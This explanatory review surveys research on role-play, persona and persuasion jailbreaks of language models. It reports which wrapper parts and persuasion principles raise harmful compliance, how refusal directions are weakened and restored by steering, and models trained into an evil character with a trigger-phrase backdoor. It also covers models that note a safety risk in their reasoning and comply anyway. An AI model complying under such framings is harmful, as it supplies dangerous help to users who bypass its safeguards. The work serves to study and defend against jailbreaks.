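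Collu and colleagues report that they couldn't reproduce Shah and colleagues' attack because the model kept flagging the prompts as policy violations. Yet the same kind of prompt still worked on newer open models. *The Assistant Axis* tested 1,100 pairs of persona prompt and question from Shah and colleagues' dataset on Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which came out in 2024 and 2025. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of answers were harmful with the personas, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. The grader agreed with a human evaluator on 91.6% of 200 sampled answers, so the high rates are unlikely to come from counting every non-refusal as harmful.

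### Taking the wrapper apart

To learn what the persona contributes, researchers need to keep the request fixed and add or remove one part of the surrounding prompt at a time. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) does this with the persona (including its assignment) before the request, the scenario around it, and the answering instructions after it.

Each part can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, from the bare request to the complete wrapper. The researchers wrote four wrappers, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical research. They applied every combination to 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, another standard list. They kept the chat format and the policy on system messages the same.

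A language model sorted the answers into refusal, harmful compliance and "other", which includes safe discussion, irrelevant text and answers with too little substance to help. The main results cover three small open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B) and weight each model, benchmark and wrapper equally.

| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
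| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

Each part had little effect on its own. The persona added 3.7 percentage points of harmful compliance, the scenario 5.4 and the instructions 12.5. Combining the scenario with the instructions raised the rate by 52 points, compared with the roughly 18 points expected from adding their separate effects.

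The persona followed the same pattern. It raised harmful compliance by 31.2 points when the prompt already included the scenario and by 24.5 when it already included the instructions. When both were present it added only 14.4 points, but compliance was already at 65.8%, so this was about two fifths of the possible increase. The persona alone converted only about 4% of the answers that weren't already harmful. It seems to have much effect only when combined with some other part of the wrapper, though no particular part is required.

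The table also shows why refusal and harmful compliance need separate counts. Combining a persona with a scenario left a refusal rate of 23.6%, and combining a scenario with instructions left 23.7%, but the second combination produced harmful answers 15 percentage points more often. The first had more answers in the "other" category, where the model neither refused nor gave much help. Counting only non-refusals would have made the two combinations look equally effective.

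Chowdhury and colleagues later added Qwen3 14B, a 2025 model. Averaged over all four models, the persona added 12.4 points when the scenario and instructions were both present. Without a persona, the scenario added 38.4 points to a prompt that already had the instructions, and the instructions added 53.7 points to a prompt that already had the scenario.

### How firm the persona figure is

The sampling error on the 12.4 points is small, with a 95% interval from 10.8 to 14.0. The labels are a bigger concern, because the grader marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain, including 8,001 it had classed as harmful compliance. Some uncertainty is hard to avoid with these wrappers, because they ask for professional reports on threats, and a general description of an attack can be either harmless background or a usable plan. The researchers did not have people check a representative sample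 of the final labels.

They therefore calculated how far the results could shift if the doubtful labels were wrong in the most damaging way. If every answer that was uncertain or in the "other" category could change, the persona's effect could lie anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3 points. The scenario's effect when the instructions were present would still be at least +9.9 points, and the instructions' effect when the scenario was present would be at least +17.9. These are worst cases and not estimates of the real error, but they leave the persona's contribution less certain than the other two.

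The study also reports an earlier set of runs in which the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of plain requests, depending on the model and benchmark, but only 0% to 10.4% of requests with a complete wrapper. For Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain requests also had a line in the system message telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, while the wrapped requests didn't. Part of the fall in refusals could come from the missing line.

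The comparison is cleaner for Gemma, because its chat format doesn't support a system message and neither condition had one. Its refusal rate still fell from 52.7% to 4.2% on AdvBench and from 41.0% to 5.9% on HarmBench. Refusals also fell from 78.0% to 4.4% across the three models in the eight-combination experiment, which kept the system message constant too.

Even Gemma's baseline refusal rate depends on the grader. On plain AdvBench requests, it was 52.7% in the earlier runs, which identified refusals by searching for set phrases, and 98.8% in the eight-combination experiment, which used a language model as the grader. The answers and the selection of requests also differed, but the gap is so large that the phrase search probably missed many refusals.

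### Why a lone persona can do so little or so much

A persona alone added 3.7 points in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment and at least 60 in *The Assistant Axis*. One difference between the experiments is the choice of characters. Chowdhury and colleagues used analysts, officers and historians, who have a professional reason to discuss a threat but no particular wish to cause one. The prompts in *The Assistant Axis* came from an attack that used characters chosen because they were likely to comply, such as an extremist who promotes violence.

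The questions also differed. AdvBench requests are openly harmful, so the persona has to keep the model from refusing. In *The Assistant Axis*, the extremist was asked which tactics can disrupt businesses that harm the environment. That question has both a lawful answer, such as a boycott, and a violent one, and the persona makes the violent one more likely. The persona's position in the prompt may matter too, since Chowdhury and colleagues put their personas in the user's message and the other experiment used the system message. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

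Another test in *The Assistant Axis* gives some evidence that a character's morals affect how harmful the model's answers are. The researchers had Qwen 3 32B play one of 275 roles while answering an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The demon role led to more harmful answers than the angel role, although both were about equally far from the assistant persona by internal measurements. Each conversation used only one role, so these are still single-persona results.

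Well-behaved personas can also have an effect by themselves. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a safety-monitoring persona raised refusals of jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9% on one benchmark. This is a change in refusals rather than harmful compliance, but it suggests that the good character in a pair may also influence the model's behavior.

### What this implies for good-cop bad-cop framing

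A typical paired jailbreak, in Chowdhury and colleagues' terms, combines two personas with answering instructions. If their results carry over, calling one character a "bad cop" would do little by itself when the request is openly harmful, and most of the effect would depend on the surrounding task and scenario.

These results may well not apply to good-cop bad-cop prompts. The experiment's instructions asked for detailed professional documents, which pushes a model towards useful content more strongly than asking for two answers does. Its personas were also respectable, and a bad cop might make a model more compliant or more suspicious. Most importantly, no condition included a second character, so the experiment can't show whether a good cop who refuses first would help the bad one, hinder it or make no difference.

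A test of the good-cop bad-cop pair would also need a grader that can handle a refusal and harmful content in the same answer, since the answer contains both when the good cop refuses and the bad cop complies. A search for refusal phrases would count this as a failed attack. StrongREJECT's formula would give it zero if the grader took the good cop's line as the model's refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues' rules would count it as harmful compliance, because under those rules a refusal doesn't excuse harmful help that follows it.

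## What changes inside a model when role-play reverses a refusal?

A role-play wrapper can get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, even though the request is still stated plainly. The story might keep the model from distinguishing the request from a harmless one. The model might also still represent the difference internally but not refuse, or it might answer as a character who has no objection. All three would produce the same answer, so to distinguish them researchers have to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

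Researchers need open models to study these internal changes. The results below come from small and mid-sized members of a few open families, not from the strongest commercial systems. The experiments use single personas, complete role-play wrappers or specially trained models, and none uses a good-cop bad-cop pair.

### How researchers find a direction

A model represents each token of its context as a list of thousands of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. To find a pattern related to refusal, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They average the activations for each set, at the same layer and the same position in the text, and subtract one average from the other:

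r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 2) while harmless ones averaged (1, 2). The direction r is the difference between these averages, (4, 0), because they differ only in the first number. Researchers can add r to the activation of a harmless request, which moves it towards the harmful ones, or remove the part of an activation that lies along r. Both are forms of steering, and they show whether the direction affects the model's behaviour or is only correlated with it.

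In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They computed a candidate direction at every layer and at each position between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer, then kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on other requests. Removing that direction throughout a model largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, for example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

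The "single direction" of the title needs some qualification, because context still made a large difference after the direction was removed. Without it, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests when it had no system message, but to only 22.6% with its default system message, which contains safety guidelines. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes later work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that can each control refusal.

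*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, beyond the model's ability or too vague. Each category has its own direction, and the safety-related ones resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Yet steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off, in which a model that refuses more of the harmful requests also refuses more of the harmless ones. So a refusal direction is useful for controlling how often a model refuses, but it probably isn't the whole mechanism.

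### Harmfulness and refusal are different signals

The direction found by this subtraction could track either how harmful a request is or whether the model is about to refuse it, because models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They examined Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at two positions: the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template, which is the fixed formatting that follows the request and signals that the answer should begin.

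Activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the template. Harmful requests that the model accepted had activations closer to those of other harmful requests at the first position, and closer to those of accepted requests at the second. Wrongly refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. Removing the template tokens after the request lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, and the other two models' rates by about 15 and 17 percentage points.

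Grouping alone doesn't show that the model uses the two signals differently, so Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which the signals should produce opposite answers. They took a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and added a question about whether it could cause harm. The model normally answers no. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, while steering along the refusal direction left it at no. That is fairly strong evidence for two signals, since with a single combined signal, both kinds of steering should have had the same effect on the answer.

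They then looked at three kinds of jailbreak: computer-optimised suffixes, persuasive rewordings and ready-made prompt templates. Some of these weakened the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact. However, the experiment didn't isolate role-play.

### What a role-play wrapper does to the two signals

Chowdhury and colleagues, who broke the role-play wrapper into parts in their experiment, also measured how the complete wrapper affects the model's activations. For every harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic, form and kind of output. They put both requests into the same wrapper and took the difference between the average activations for the harmful and harmless requests. Because the wrapper's wording is identical in both, most of its own effect cancels out, leaving the difference between harmful and harmless requests. They computed the same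 difference for the requests without the wrapper as a reference.

The projection score compares the contrast inside the wrapper, δ, with the plain reference, r:

score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong along the original direction as it was without the wrapper, and a score of 0 means none of it remains along that direction. If the reference is (4, 0), as in the earlier example, and the contrast inside the wrapper is (1, 3), the score is 4/16, or 0.25. The contrast is still about 3.2 units long, compared with 4 before, but most of it now points in a different direction.

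The researchers used only harmful requests that a model refused without the wrapper, and grouped them by whether adding the wrapper reversed the refusal. They averaged the scores over the last quarter of the layers. The ranges below cover Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B.

| Requests from | Where measured | Refusal reversed | Refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | The request | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.83 |
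| AdvBench | Where the answer begins | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | The request | 0.79–0.85 | 0.76–0.85 |
| HarmBench | Where the answer begins | 0.17–0.25 | 0.35–0.40 |

The scores are high at the request and hardly depend on whether the model still refused. They fall sharply where the answer begins, most of all when role-play reversed the refusal. The researchers call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation". The wrapper apparently doesn't work by making the harmful request look harmless, at least not where the request appears.

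The contrast at the start of the answer can weaken by well over half even when the model goes on to refuse. There is also no single score below which the model stops refusing. For Llama on AdvBench, the score averaged 0.26 when the historical-research wrapper reversed a refusal, but 0.15 when the model still refused under the military wrapper. The 0.15 average comes from only five requests, but it is a reason not to treat the score as a safety gauge that works across prompts.

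A low score can mean that the contrast has shrunk or changed direction, and both happened here. In Llama on AdvBench, the contrast kept about 29% of its plain length at the start of the answer, compared with 99% at the request. Its alignment with the reference, where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 at the start of the answer and 0.81 at the request. Shrinking was the more consistent sign of a reversed refusal. In all 20 comparisons between reversed and surviving refusals, the contrast lost more of its length in the reversed group, but its alignment was worse in that group in only 13.

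### How much the measurements can bear

Part of this result follows from how these models process text. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so instructions on how to answer that come after the request can't change the activations at the request. They can affect only later positions, including the start of the answer. Some of the preserved contrast is therefore guaranteed, and the difference between the two positions doesn't prove that a signal was lost between them. The persona and scenario come before the request and could have changed the activations there, so the preserved contrast is more informative about them.

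There were also few surviving refusals. With the academic wrapper on AdvBench, only four remained in Llama and none in Gemma or Qwen2.5. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the comparison with a shared reference and left out wrappers with few surviving refusals, and the gap persisted in every model. The mismatched system messages could also affect this result, but Gemma, which had no system message in either condition, showed the same pattern.

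### Restoring the refusal

To test whether the weakened contrast matters, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part back to the activations at the start of the answer and left the prompt unchanged. At the best settings, Llama refused all the requests that each wrapper had previously got through. Removing the contrast from plain requests eliminated up to 96.8% of refusals in one model.

These are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, and the researchers built the edits from the same requests they used to test them. The effect also varied a lot. In Qwen3 14B, the edit raised refusals by 99.2 points in the security-exercise wrapper, restoring nearly all of them, but by only 0.2 points in the military one.

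A stricter test used separate requests for designing and evaluating the edits. The researchers measured how adding one part of the wrapper at a time, such as the scenario, shifted the average activations at the start of the answer, then undid that shift without changing the prompt. When the prompt included the answering instructions but no persona, undoing the scenario's shift cut harmful compliance by 54.5 points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma.

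But scenario steering also raised refusal of the matched harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. An edit that makes a model refuse nearly everything has not restored its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The experiments show that activations at the start of the answer influence whether the model refuses, but they don't identify a specific safety mechanism that role-play switches off or provide a ready-made fix.

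Undoing the persona's own shift in the complete wrapper reduced harmful compliance by 16.1 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama, and had almost no effect in the two Qwen models. That is roughly what one would expect if the persona contributes little once the scenario and instructions are in place. But the persona's presence changed how other edits worked. Undoing the shift from the answering instructions cut Llama's harmful compliance by 29.4 points without a persona in the prompt, but did not reduce it with one (compliance rose by 1.6 points). The persona may give the model another route to the same answer, or the edit may simply fit the new prompt less well. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

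In Llama, the researchers also traced part of the scenario's effect to three attention heads, components that carry information between tokens. Replacing the heads' outputs with those recorded without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points. Inserting outputs recorded with the scenario into a prompt without it raised compliance by 20.5 points. The researchers suspected that the heads respond to the difference between acting out a scenario and analysing it. But swapping outputs between two wordings of the instruction to analyse also changed the results, so it is still unclear what the heads respond to.

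### Models that write down the risk and comply anyway

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Knowing-but-doing*, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied role-play jailbreaks. According to a summary by Chowdhury and colleagues, the study found that models can comply with a harmful request even when their reasoning acknowledges the safety risk. Qin and colleagues relate this to moral disengagement, the psychological term for the ways people excuse conduct they would normally condemn.

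The finding fits well with the idea that a harmfulness signal persists inside the model even when it doesn't refuse. But it is a separate kind of evidence, because written reasoning is model output, not a direct record of activations. A model playing a threat analyst might mention a risk simply because a threat analyst's report would.

Chowdhury and colleagues' results suggest that letting a model reason does little by itself to reduce harmful compliance. They ran Qwen3 14B in the complete wrappers with its thinking mode off and then on. Turning it on lowered harmful compliance from 97.4% to 91.6% on AdvBench and from 88.9% to 88.6% on HarmBench. A safeguard that only checks whether the reasoning mentions harm could therefore miss the failure, because the model may mention the harm and still comply.

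### How far the model is from the assistant

The measurements so far concern whether the model refuses, while the persona selection account concerns which character is answering. *The Assistant Axis* looks for that character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They had each model play 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and bard. Each role answered 240 questions under five differently worded system messages, giving 1,200 answers per role. A language model judged how fully each answer took on the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't do so sufficiently. They averaged the activations over each role's answers and did the same for the ordinary assistant. The axis is again a subtraction:

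axis = average(ordinary assistant) − average(fully played roles)

The researchers also searched for the main ways the roles differ, without using the assistant's position. In all three models, the largest difference closely matched the axis. The ordinary assistant was near one extreme, close to reviewers, evaluators and consultants, and characters such as bards and ghosts were at the other end. On the other main dimensions, the assistant was somewhere in the middle.

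A position on the axis therefore indicates how much the current character resembles the assistant, not how good the character is, so an angel and a demon can be about equally far from the assistant.

Steering shows that the axis affects behaviour. Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, even when its prompt told it to be an economist. When steered away from the assistant, it claimed to be an economist from São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Steering towards the assistant made the persona jailbreaks less effective. The models usually still answered the question, but harmlessly, such as by suggesting a boycott when the unsteered model had suggested vandalism.

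### Conversations that cause drift

A model can also leave the assistant persona without anyone assigning it another. To study this, the researchers had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

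The model stayed near its assistant persona when users asked technical questions, requested practical instructions or set clearly limited tasks. It moved away when they disclosed emotional distress, pressed it to reflect on its own nature, or requested a specific authorial voice. For the novel, this suggests that asking for a list of slow chapters would keep the model near the assistant persona, while asking for a brutal critic's voice would move it away. The researchers didn't test these two requests.

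The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. Although drift can look gradual over a whole conversation, the model's current position seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. The user's messages are themselves products of the conversation, however.

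Distance from the assistant persona modestly predicts harmful answers. In the test where Qwen was asked harmful questions after playing a role, the position of its first answer on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end and more common further away. Leaving the assistant persona seems to make a harmful character possible but not inevitable.

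These conclusions are limited because the users were simulated, none of the three models was a frontier system even at the time, and all of them answered without a reasoning stage. The researchers also assumed that a straight line through the activations captures the assistant's character, which they think is probably too simple.

### Models trained to be evil

A prompt asks a model to take on a character for one conversation, but training can make a character part of the model. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5 play an evil assistant answering ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance, then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on the answers.

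The researchers gave the original and retrained models the same 100 malicious requests, framed to suit an evil character. An answer counted as a success only if someone could act on it. The attack success rate rose from 1% to 76% in Llama and from 0% to 81% in Qwen.

The framing did almost nothing to the original models, whose rates stayed near zero, until training had supplied the character. These figures therefore show that a character acquired in training can make a model far more responsive to prompts that match it, but they don't show what a persona prompt does to an ordinary instruct model. The character did not have to be evil. Training the models to flatter users raised success to 56% and 45%, and training them to make up facts raised it to 72% and 81%.

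A second experiment makes it less likely that the extra training simply wore away the models' ability to refuse, at least as a general explanation. Su and colleagues trained models to be evil only when a trigger phrase appeared, using 500 examples with the phrase and 500 without. With the trigger, malicious requests succeeded 89% of the time in Llama and 95% in Qwen. Without it, the models still refused 95% and 97% of such requests, respectively, so the harmful character could remain inactive until the phrase appeared.

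Su and colleagues found a direction for the evil trait and measured how strongly each answer's activations pointed along it. Successful jailbreaks scored high, while malicious requests that the model refused stayed near the baseline. The measurement averages over the answer, so the harmful text in a successful jailbreak could account for some of the difference, which weakens the evidence. Su and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational, and they didn't steer along the direction to test whether it caused the harmful answers.

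### Weakened refusal and a changed character

Weakened refusal and a changed character may be compatible explanations, partly because researchers measured them at different points. Chowdhury and colleagues took their measurements just before the answer begins, while the positions on the Assistant Axis and the evil direction are averages over the answer itself. The change of character could weaken the refusal, or the refusal could fail first and writing a harmful answer could then move the model away from the assistant character.

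*The Assistant Axis* describes a conversation which suggests that a model's refusals can change with its position relative to the assistant. A jailbreak had Qwen play a broker who trades in inside information. This moved Qwen far from the assistant, and it consistently supplied unethical information. The user then asked ordinary questions that needed explanations, and Qwen drifted back to the assistant's usual range. When the user next made a harmful request, for a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. This is weak evidence at best, because it is a single example and the request changed along with the position.

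Other results suggest that a model can stop refusing without much change in character. Chowdhury and colleagues' personas included analysts, and in Gemma and Qwen "analyst" is one of the roles nearest the assistant end of the main dimension. If that also holds for the smaller models in the experiment, at least some of those wrappers may have removed refusals while the model still resembled the assistant. Steering towards the assistant also changed what the model said far more than whether it refused, which supports a separation between character and refusal.

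Weakened refusal and the change of character are most plausibly two parts of one process. Weakened refusal probably matters most for openly harmful requests, and the change of character for questions that also have a harmless answer.

A direct test would record both the refusal contrast and the position on the axis for the same prompts, then restore one and check whether that also restores the other. For good-cop bad-cop framing, researchers would need to measure at the start of the answer and again where the bad cop's lines begin, because the first measurement comes before either character has spoken and can't include the effect of the good cop's refusal.

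## Does pressure followed by kindness work on models as it does on people?

In the version of good-cop bad-cop framing closest to a police interrogation, the model plays no character and only the tone of the user's messages changes. Psychologists have tested pressure followed by kindness on people, and other researchers have tested persuasion on models, but apparently nobody has tested pressure followed by kindness on models.

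### What the tactic does to people

In *Emotional Contrast Strategies as Means of Social Influence*, Rafaeli and Sutton (1991) studied how criminal interrogators and bill collectors use contrasting emotions to get people to comply. In *The Good Cop, Bad Cop Negotiation Strategy*, Harvard's Program on Negotiation reports Sutton's explanation that the contrast makes the good cop's offers look more generous and the bad cop's threats look worse. The article adds that people tend to like those who agree with them, especially when a demanding partner is present. People also have a practical reason to give in, because turning down the nice negotiator may leave them with the tough one's offer.

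In *"Fear-Then-Relief" Procedure for Producing Compliance*, Dolinski and Nawrat (1998) tested the good-cop bad-cop sequence without interrogators. They ran four field studies and one laboratory experiment. In some, people found what looked like a parking ticket but was actually an advertisement for a hair product. In others, jaywalkers heard a whistle and turned to find a smiling joker instead of a police officer. The researchers then made a request, such as filling out a tedious questionnaire or giving money to an orphanage. People whose fear had been suddenly relieved were more likely to agree.

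The usual explanation is that sudden relief leaves people briefly unable to think properly about what they are being asked. *Fear-then-relief, mindlessness, and cognitive deficits* (2002) tested this in four studies. When the researchers made relieved participants think carefully, compliance fell to the level of the control group. In another of the four, people who had just been frightened and relieved took longer to recognise emotions on faces. Dolinski (2011), reviewing his and his colleagues' work, reports that this "emotional see-saw" also increases compliance with commands and suggestions.

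These explanations predict different effects of order. Relief depends on the threat coming first. Contrast can work in either order because a threat can also look worse after kindness, so a good cop who goes first might still have some effect.

A charity donation is a much smaller concession than a confession, and the evidence from interrogation itself is limited. Sambrano, Masip and Blandón-Gitlin (2021) say in *How emotions affect judgement and decision making in an interrogation scenario* that little research exists on emotion in forensic settings, and their own study used a hypothetical interrogation.

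### What could carry over to a model

Relief is the mechanism least likely to carry over from people to models. In people, it follows fear and temporarily impairs thinking, and no one has demonstrated either step in a language model. A chatbot also lacks a suspect's practical reason to choose the good cop, because refusing the friendly user doesn't leave it alone with the hostile one.

A model could still produce the same behaviour without feeling any relief. Its training text includes many scenes in which a frightened character opens up to the first person who is kind, and on the simulator view, a similar scene in a conversation makes a similar reply more probable. But the good-cop bad-cop routine is also a well-known trick, and in many stories the suspect sees through it, so a model could have learned either to yield to the tactic or to recognise it.

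Contrast, liking and reciprocity (the sense that a favour should be returned) might carry over in the same way. Of these, researchers have tested liking and reciprocity on models fairly directly, but only individually and never as part of a good-cop bad-cop sequence.

### Forty ways to persuade a 2023 model

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) listed 40 persuasion techniques from social science. A good cop might use several of them, such as compliments and encouragement, and one, threats, belongs to the bad cop. They trained a model to rewrite harmful requests using a named technique, then produced 20 versions of each of 42 requests for every technique and sent all 33,600 prompts to GPT-3.5. A second model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success.

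GPT-3.5 refused all the plain requests. Logical appeals and endorsements from authorities were among the most effective techniques, succeeding more than 60% of the time for some kinds of request. Threats, the closest this experiment comes to testing a bad cop, were generally less effective, which gives little reason to think that hostility alone gets an answer. But each prompt used one technique in one message, so the threat was still in force when the model replied, whereas in the police tactic it has eased by the time the good cop asks.

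The rewriting also changed the content of the request, not just its tone. In one published example, a request about homemade explosives became a request for a high-level description of the chemistry, surrounded by expressions of distress. A model might answer because the new request seems less dangerous, regardless of the emotion. Scoring the answers against the original request reduces this problem, but doesn't show whether the emotion or the milder request made the difference.

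In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues tried the techniques one after another, each in a new session, until one worked. Within ten rounds, they got harmful answers to at least 92% of 50 requests from each of Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten rounds of 40 techniques allow up to 400 attempts per request, so the figure is weak evidence of how persuasive any one message was. The same method failed on two early Claude models in three rounds. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

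### Seven principles and their controls

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tests seven persuasion principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of its co-authors. Each persuasive prompt has a control of similar length, tone and context, which makes the effect of persuasion easier to isolate. For authority, the user claims that a famous AI developer promised the model would help, while in the control the promise comes from someone who knows nothing about AI.

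The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to synthesize lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each request, they tested seven persuasion principles, each with a control version and a persuasion version, and ran 1,000 conversations for each of the 28 combinations. On average, the model complied in 33.3% of control conversations and 72.0% of persuasion conversations. Adding three more insults and two more drugs reduced the average effect to about 28 percentage points. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, the principles raised compliance in only about half of the conversations. In the rest, compliance was already too high or too low for persuasion to show an effect.

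Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues then tested three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on (*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, 2026). They asked the models how to synthesize six regulated substances, chosen because the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused in a pilot. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table gives the rates for each principle, with the control first.

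| Principle | GPT-4o mini, insult | GPT-4o mini, lidocaine | Three newer models, six substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 18.8% → 100% | 0.7% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
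| Social proof | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |

None of the seven persuasion principles involves hostility. Liking and reciprocity are the closest to what a good cop does, and they had the smallest effects on the newer models, about seven points each. Unity, a sense of shared identity, added 22 points, and commitment, in which the model first agrees to a milder request, added 36.

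GPT-4o mini explained how to make lidocaine in 0.7% of the control conversations for commitment and 99.9% of those for liking. Both controls made the same request and neither was meant to persuade, so some incidental difference in wording must have had a very large effect.

The newer study has a similar complication. In its published examples, the control for commitment is the bare question, and models complied with it 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity beat their matched controls, but all four had compliance rates below 47%, so a user who wanted the answer would apparently have done at least as well by just asking.

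One reason may be that several of these examples are role-play scenarios. Both the persuasive version and the control tell the model that it is a chemistry student, but the person asking differs. *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, a July 2026 article by Knowledge at Wharton, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with a request about a steroid 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% of the time when "your sister" asked. She is the character's sister, so this result concerns persuasion within a role-play rather than an attempt to charm the assistant itself.

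The large number of conversations can also make the results seem more certain than they are. Meincke and colleagues describe writing one pair of prompts for each principle, so thousands of repetitions measure the effect of that pair precisely but provide much weaker evidence about the principle. They warn against using the results to rank the principles, because the effects varied with how they worded each one.

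### Does thinking protect a model?

In people, thinking carefully removed the effect of fear followed by relief. The newer models reasoned before they answered, but all seven principles still raised their compliance. The models sometimes noticed what the user was doing, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to butter it up.

The average effect was 16 points, compared with about 39 in 2025. The earlier study's inclusion of a mild insult probably explains little of the gap, because its effect on the lidocaine request alone was 38 points. Some of the difference may come from reasoning, newer safety training, different substances or the newer study's grading, which had a category for partial compliance. Every model in the newer study had reasoning turned on, so the study can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

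Meincke and colleagues say they don't know for certain what causes the persuasion effects. They think the most plausible explanation is that models learned social patterns from human text, and that training on human feedback then rewarded polite and cooperative answers. The persuasive prompts can also contain relevant information. A claim that students commonly look for ways to make a substance suggests that the question is routine, and a model might reasonably take that into account without responding to social pressure. A hostile or friendly tone carries much less of this information, so its effect could well be weaker.

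### Compliance and accuracy

People also threaten models or promise them tips to try to get *better* answers. Whether that works is a separate question from whether a threat can reverse a refusal.

A model would answer an ordinary chemistry exam question without a threat, and adding one doesn't increase its knowledge of chemistry. The threat could help only by changing how the model works through the problem. If the model would refuse a request, it may already be able to write the answer, and a small change in the prompt could be enough to make it comply. A threat that doesn't improve exam scores could therefore still increase harmful compliance, and the reverse is also possible.

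Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to make answers worse. The newer persuasion study counted an answer as full compliance if it gave a substantive method with specific quantities, temperatures or yields, so a detailed recipe that didn't work could have met that standard. Similarly, an hour of alternating abuse and sympathy might finally get the chatbot to call a chapter of the novel from the first section dull, even though the chapter might be good.

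### How to test the two cops

A proper test would put two messages before the same final request and change only their tone. At a minimum, it needs five conditions:

- hostile, then hostile
- friendly, then friendly
- hostile, then friendly
- friendly, then hostile
- neutral, then neutral

All the messages should be the same length and contain the same information. A friendly message that mentions the user's credentials, for example, would test authority as well as kindness.

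The difference between the two mixed conditions gives the effect of order:

order effect = compliance(hostile → friendly) − compliance(friendly → hostile)

Suppose this comes to 60% − 45%, or 15 points. The police tactic could explain the difference, but it may only mean that the model responds to the tone of the latest message. In the *Assistant Axis* experiments, the user's latest message accounted for most of the variation in how far the model's next answer was from the assistant persona, which gives some reason to suspect the second explanation.

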